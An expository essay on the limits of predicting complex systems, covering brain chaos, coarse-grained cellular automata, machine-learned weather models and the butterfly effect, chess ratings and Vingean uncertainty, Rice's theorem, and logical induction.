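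Better scanners might one day map a living brain, and no known physics rules this out if the important details are classical. But even with a perfect map and an unlimited computer, the predictor would still make errors in measuring the brain's starting state. During a seizure, such errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. If the predictor measured the starting state to one part in a billion, the errors would take about 30 doublings to become as large as the brain activity itself, so a detailed forecast would last 9 to 15 seconds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend it to 12 to 20 seconds.

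## Predicting without a faithful simulation

Even with unlimited computing, a detailed forecast of a brain might stay accurate for only seconds, but few predictors need to know about every neuron. The LessWrong forum post *Dreams of AIXI* starts from AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which considers every environment a computer could run. It concludes that "simulation is the core of intelligence", and that as agents gain computing power, their simulations will come close to the fidelity of real universes. Commenters on the post argued about how much an intelligent agent would simulate.

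A commenter replied that a capable agent would almost never need to know everything a program will do. The owner of a chess program wants it to make legal moves and win often. A bank wants its software to block unauthorised payments, record every transfer and never create or lose money. The commenter thought an agent could establish such facts by reasoning about the program, and would rarely run it. The post's author answered that engineers simulate how an aircraft will fly before they build it, and that proofs about large programs had been enormously expensive. He added that anyone with a perfect simulation of a rival chess program could use the simulation to build a program that always beats the rival.

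AIXI gives the post little support. It favours short programs that match its observations, whether or not they reproduce anything it can't observe. The full laws of physics might be the shortest such program, but AIXI can run them only because its definition ignores running time. Another commenter objected that our universe is too small for a search like AIXI's. Lloyd's estimate of the universe's computing capacity, about 10^120 operations so far, supports this. There are about 2.6 × 10^120 programs of 400 bits, the size of about 50 characters of text, so the universe couldn't have run even one step of each.

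Running a simulation takes time, so a real agent has a reason to look for faster methods. How well they work depends on what the agent is trying to predict.

### Grouping cells into blocks

One cheaper method is coarse-graining, which replaces many small parts of a system with a few large ones and looks for a rule that the large parts follow. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried it on all 256 of Wolfram's elementary cellular automata. For each automaton, they searched for a coarse version in three steps:

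1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells, and run the automaton N steps at a time.
2. Choose a way of turning every possible block into a single coarse cell. This step throws information away.
3. Check whether a block's coarse value after N steps always depends only on the earlier coarse values of that block and its two neighbours. If it doesn't, try another choice.

Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if it and its neighbours were 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. The blocks then follow rule 128, a far simpler rule under which a block becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1.

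We can check this by hand. Under rule 146, three adjacent cells can all be 1 only if the five cells centred on them were all 1 one step earlier. Those five need seven 1s the step before, and those seven need nine, which is three full blocks. So a solid stretch of 1s loses one cell at each end each step, and no new stretch of three or more can form. A predictor that sees 3,000 1s in a row can tell at once that the stretch will be gone after 1,500 steps, but not which individual cells will be 1 by then.

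Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules, but many of these versions are no simpler than the original. Rule 102, for example, turns into itself when we replace each pair of cells with its sum (counting 1 + 1 as 0). Among the rules with complex behaviour, they name five that have a simpler coarse version: 18, 54, 110, 126 and 146, along with their equivalents under swapping left and right or 0 and 1. For all of these except rule 146 and its equivalents, the simpler version is rule 0, under which every coarse cell is 0 after one step. For rule 110, this means only that the pattern 01010 can never appear after the starting row, which is always true but almost useless as a forecast. They found no coarse version of rule 30, though they might have found one with larger blocks than their computers could handle.

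A simple large-scale rule is compatible with computational irreducibility, because irreducibility concerns the complete state. Two starting rows with the same coarse cells can develop very differently under rule 146, and the differences can spread without limit, yet their coarse cells will always agree. Israeli and Goldenfeld also describe an automaton in which every cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. However hard the letters are to predict, anyone who cares only about the digits can ignore them. (They take rule 110 to be irreducible, though nobody has proved it.)

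### Weather models that learn from past weather

Weather forecasters have always used coarse models because nobody can follow every gust. A conventional model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each part changes over a short time. A learned model does not use these equations. Instead, researchers typically train a neural network on about 40 years of reconstructed global weather to predict the weather 6 to 24 hours ahead (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*). To forecast further ahead, the network uses its own output as the new starting point and repeats the process.

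Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that these models beat the best physical models on many common accuracy measures with a tiny fraction of the computation, and that leading forecasting centres are putting them into use. They do worse on extremes with no precedent in the training data.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, give figures for one comparison. They ran three-day forecasts with the learned model Pangu-Weather and with ICON, a physical model, at two levels of detail:

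| Model | Grid spacing | Main time step | Processor-core hours per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather | about 28 km | 24 hours | 16 |
| ICON, coarse | 20 km | 36 seconds | 2,900 |
| ICON, fine | 2.5 km | 4.5 seconds | 1,300,000 |

Three days into their forecasts, all the models had similar errors in high-altitude wind, between 4.6 and 4.9 metres a second, with Pangu-Weather's slightly smaller than the rest. Not counting its training, Pangu-Weather needed about 1/180 as much computing as the coarse version of ICON. The fine version of ICON needed far more computing because it calculated individual storm systems, which Pangu-Weather doesn't represent.

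### Tiny errors that grow too slowly

Selz and Craig wanted to know whether Pangu-Weather would reproduce the butterfly effect. In everyday speech, the term means that small causes can have large results, but meteorologists often use it for a stricter limit on forecasting than ordinary chaos imposes. In ordinary chaos, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that in the atmosphere each improvement gains less time than the one before, because errors on small scales grow faster and then spread to larger ones. If the first tenfold improvement added four days, the next two, the next one and so on, all the improvements together would never add more than eight days. Simulations with physical models suggest that even a tiny disturbance affects the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

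Selz and Craig started several forecasts from almost identical conditions, with differences a thousand times smaller than current measurement errors. In ICON, the differences grew extremely fast for the first few hours, then more slowly. In Pangu-Weather, they grew at about the same rate as large errors do. After three days, the spread among Pangu-Weather's forecasts, measured by squared differences in wind, was about 100,000 times too small. Anyone who relied on Pangu-Weather to understand the atmosphere would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

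Later models have the same fault. In their follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested six learned models of different designs, including one that combines a neural network with physical equations. Some showed no fast early growth of small errors. Others did, but the growth came from numerical noise and in some cases disappeared when the same model ran on a different kind of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four recent probabilistic models also reproduce the fast early growth poorly.

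Leaving out the fast growth of small errors does little harm to everyday forecasts. Selz and Craig estimate that this growth becomes the main source of error only once measurement errors fall to 10 or 20% of their present size. Leaving it out may even help. Hassanzadeh and colleagues separately ran two of Pangu-Weather's networks, one that moves forward 24 hours at a time and one that moves forward an hour at a time. The hourly network showed error growth much more like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour network.

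Their explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small, fast processes on the larger weather without reproducing their rapid error growth. The Pangu-Weather comparison is imperfect evidence for this, because the hourly network has to run 24 times as often, so its own errors have more chances to build up. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found further support in a much simpler mathematical system that couples slow and fast variables. Errors in a network trained only on the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than in the system itself, and the network forecast those variables better than one trained on both kinds.

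So a more faithful model can predict less accurately. A simulation that includes small-scale motions has to get them right, and if the starting measurements aren't good enough for that, using the average effect of those motions may give better predictions.

### Skill beyond thirty days

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast, another learned model, from 732 starting times in 2020. For each, they compared the forecast with the weather that followed, calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, made those changes and repeated the process many times. The changes were about as large as ordinary measurement errors. These changes cut the ten-day error by 86% on average and improved all 732 forecasts.

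In a smaller set of 61 cases, Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of weather. They scored how well the forecast's departures from the seasonal average matched the real ones, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The score stayed above 0.6, the usual threshold for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days, and the match remained statistically detectable until day 33.

But this method can't forecast next month's weather, because it needs next month's weather as an input. Vonich and Hakim claim only that starting conditions exist from which GraphCast would have followed the real weather for a month. Finding those conditions in advance is a separate, unsolved problem. GraphCast's grid is also too coarse to represent anything smaller than large weather systems.

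The result is evidence about the atmosphere only if the adjustments removed real measurement errors, and they might instead have compensated for faults in GraphCast. To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to Pangu-Weather. Its error at day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

Their next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), supports the same conclusion. They left the starting conditions alone and made small adjustments to GraphCast itself, again using the weather that had followed. This reduced its error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting conditions. Fitting a separate adjustment to the model for each day reduced it by 87%. If changing the model works about as well as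 changing the starting conditions, we can't tell from a good fit which of them was wrong. Vonich and Hakim write that the new results make them less sure of their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result.

Some of the correction was probably real. When they accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts, the average improvement in Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. In the 2025 paper, they suggest that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, in which case the lack of a butterfly effect in the learned models would be realistic. Selz and Craig's physical simulations contradict this, and fitting a model to past weather can't show which is right. The evidence for a limit of roughly two weeks is still stronger than the evidence against it.

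### Learned cues

People also predict from experience without calculating each step. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on experts such as firefighters. An experienced firefighter who recognises a typical garage fire knows what to expect and what to do. In an unfamiliar situation, the firefighter may instead run a mental simulation, for example to work out whether a harness attached in a certain place would injure the person being rescued.

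Learned cues work only where they keep leading to the same results and people soon find out whether they were right. Weather forecasters get this feedback every day, but intelligence analysts often never learn whether a judgement was correct. The same review describes a forecasting tournament on political questions, such as whether Greece would still be in the EU by a certain date. The best forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. An earlier study found that experts making much longer-range political forecasts did no better than ordinary newspaper readers. A predictor with more computing power could learn subtler cues, but only where such cues exist.

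### Expecting to lose at chess

A weak chess player who sits down against a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without being able to predict the grandmaster's next move. Chess ratings put a number on this. If two players' ratings differ by D points, the standard formula gives the weaker player an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A gap of 400 points gives about 0.09, and a gap of 800 gives about 0.01. The formula contains nothing about chess positions. Like the coffee drinker's forecast of her own choice, it uses only a record of past results.

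The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had pointed out how hard it is for writers to work out what a character smarter than themselves would do. The more capable an agent is compared with us, the less we can predict its individual actions, and the more confident we can be that it will achieve its goals. Yudkowsky's argument for the first half is that anyone who could always predict a chess grandmaster's moves could play just as well by making those moves.

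The second half depends on knowing what the player wants. Suppose the weak player assigns a probability to each move the grandmaster might make, and an imaginary opponent picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The weak player should find each of this opponent's moves just as hard to predict as the grandmaster's, but would expect a much easier game. This is because the weak player also believes that whatever the grandmaster does will turn out to be good for the grandmaster, and the probabilities leave that belief out.

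A forecast based on an agent's goals is also more likely than most to stay correct after the agent hears it. If the grandmaster is told that she will win, she has no reason to prove the forecast wrong, because she wants to win.

But the weak player can't infer from this forecast how long the game will last, which pieces will survive or what the final position will look like. If the grandmaster doesn't care about something, knowing her goal helps very little in predicting what will happen to it. The forecast also depends on identifying the goal correctly. A teacher who wants to encourage a pupil may lose on purpose, and a predictor who thought she was playing to win would be confidently wrong. The method also requires a difference in ability that affects the result. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against anyone, and between two equally strong chess players the method can't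 identify a favourite.

This also weakens the claim about building a program that always beats its rival, from the *Dreams of AIXI* dispute. A much stronger program could probably win without a perfect simulation of its rival, although having one would help it find a winning line.

### Proving what a program will do

A predictor that can read a program's text can sometimes prove a fact about the program's behaviour instead of observing it. During the same dispute, the commenter who doubted the value of simulation posted a short program to add up a list of numbers. He had never run it, and he offered $10 to anyone who could find an input that made it fail.

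A program that sums a list of numbers might answer 0 if the list is empty, and otherwise add the first number to the sum of the rest, which it finds in the same way. We can prove that it works for every finite list. It is right about the empty list. If it is right about all lists of a certain length, it is also right about lists with one more number, because it adds that number to a correct sum. So it is right about lists of length one, then two, and so on. This proof covers infinitely many lists, while a simulation would test only one at a time.

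The proof assumes that the list ends. In the programming language the commenter had used, a list can be circular, with its last item leading back to its first, and the program would then keep adding forever. He conceded that he should have excluded such lists. A proof is only as reliable as its assumptions, but here too people found the exception by reasoning rather than by running the program.

The post's author replied that he had meant something else by prediction, namely working out what a program will do with one particular input. This is a fair distinction. A bank that wants to be sure no sequence of payments makes money disappear can't test every sequence, because an input of just 100 bits has about 10^30 possible values. But for one input and a program with no helpful structure, running the program may be the best method available.

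### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Wolpert applied to self-simulating universes, also limits proofs. It shows that no program can correctly check every program for a given property of its behaviour, unless every program has that property or none does. Behaviour here means the output, if any, that a program gives for each input.

For example, the proof shows that if a checker could always tell whether a program correctly adds up every list of numbers, it could also be used to solve the halting problem.

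1. Suppose a checker C always decides correctly whether a program adds up every list.
2. Take any program M and any input w. We want to know whether M ever stops when it runs on w.
3. Write a new program Q. When Q receives a list, it sets the list aside and runs M on w. If M stops, Q then adds up the list and prints the answer.
4. If M stops on w, Q adds up every list correctly. If M never stops, Q never prints anything.
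5. So C's verdict on Q tells us whether M stops on w. No program can do this for every M and w, so C can't exist.

The same construction works for any other nontrivial property. We replace the adding step with a program that has the property, unless a program that never answers already has it, in which case we use one that lacks it.

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that answers correctly for every program. A checker that sometimes answers "don't know" is still possible. So is one that decides facts about a program's text, such as its length, or facts with a time limit, such as whether the program will stop on a given input within a thousand steps. As the commenter pointed out, programmers can avoid the problem by writing only programs they can prove things about.

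That advice helps people who write their own programs, but a predictor usually has to predict programs that other people wrote. Those people may not have cared about making them easy to check, and a rival might make them hard to check on purpose. A prudent predictor could refuse to deal with any program it can't verify, as some prisoner's dilemma programs do by defecting unless they find a proof.

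### Betting on the digits of pi

Many computations are too long to run, and nobody has proved how they will turn out, so the predictor has to settle for a probability. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much, because it requires a reasoner to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows. The definition of pi fixes all its digits, so an ideal reasoner would already know the digit in place 10^100. A real reasoner is uncertain about that digit, and Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty.

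In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for such beliefs. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day, a mechanical search adds to the list of proven statements, and the market sets new prices. Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader can be any program whose running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

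A trader exploits the market if its losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. We value the trader's shares on a given day under every combination of true and false statements that the proofs found so far don't rule out. A reasoner meets the trading criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no such trader can exploit the market.

Suppose that on day n the market opens trading in the statement "the digit of pi in place 10^n is a 7". The places soon get so large that no trader can calculate the digit in time. Suppose the market always charges 30 cents. A simple trader sells one share, waits until the proof search has settled that digit, and then sells another. If one in ten of the digits is a 7, the trader pays out an average of 10 cents per share and keeps 20. It can lose only a limited amount during an unlucky run, while its profit grows without limit,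 so it exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore can't keep charging 30 cents, and by a similar argument it can't keep charging 5, so its opening price has to approach 10 cents.

The argument assumes that 7s make up a tenth of these digits and that no trader can find a pattern in them. Both seem likely, but nobody has proved either.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer can run a logical inductor. Traders react to prices, as voters react to a published forecast, so the procedure must find prices that are still safe after the traders respond. Each trader's orders must change continuously as prices change, so a trader can't abruptly switch from buying to selling at 50 cents. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that suitable prices exist, and the procedure searches for a close approximation to them each day.

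The trading criterion alone implies many guarantees. The price of every statement eventually settles, at $1 if the statement is provable and at $0 if its opposite is. Prices can also become accurate before a proof is found. Suppose a fast program produces an endless list of other programs, all of which stop. As n grows, the price on day n of the statement that the nth program stops approaches $1, even if running that program would take vastly longer than n days. The prices come to reflect the pattern set by the programs that have already finished.

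All these guarantees are about the long run, because a trader exploits the market only if its profit grows without limit. A market that loses a million dollars to some trader and then stops losing still meets the criterion. We could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with random numbers, and it would still be a logical inductor. There is also no general way to tell from today's price how far it still has to move. The best guesses of a limit-computable oracle had the same problem. The procedure that Garrabrant and colleagues describe is far too slow for practical use.

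Logical induction therefore gives no guarantee to an agent that has to forecast one long computation by a deadline. If the agent's price for that one statement is badly wrong, a trader can win at most a dollar on each share, and the logical induction criterion allows any finite loss.
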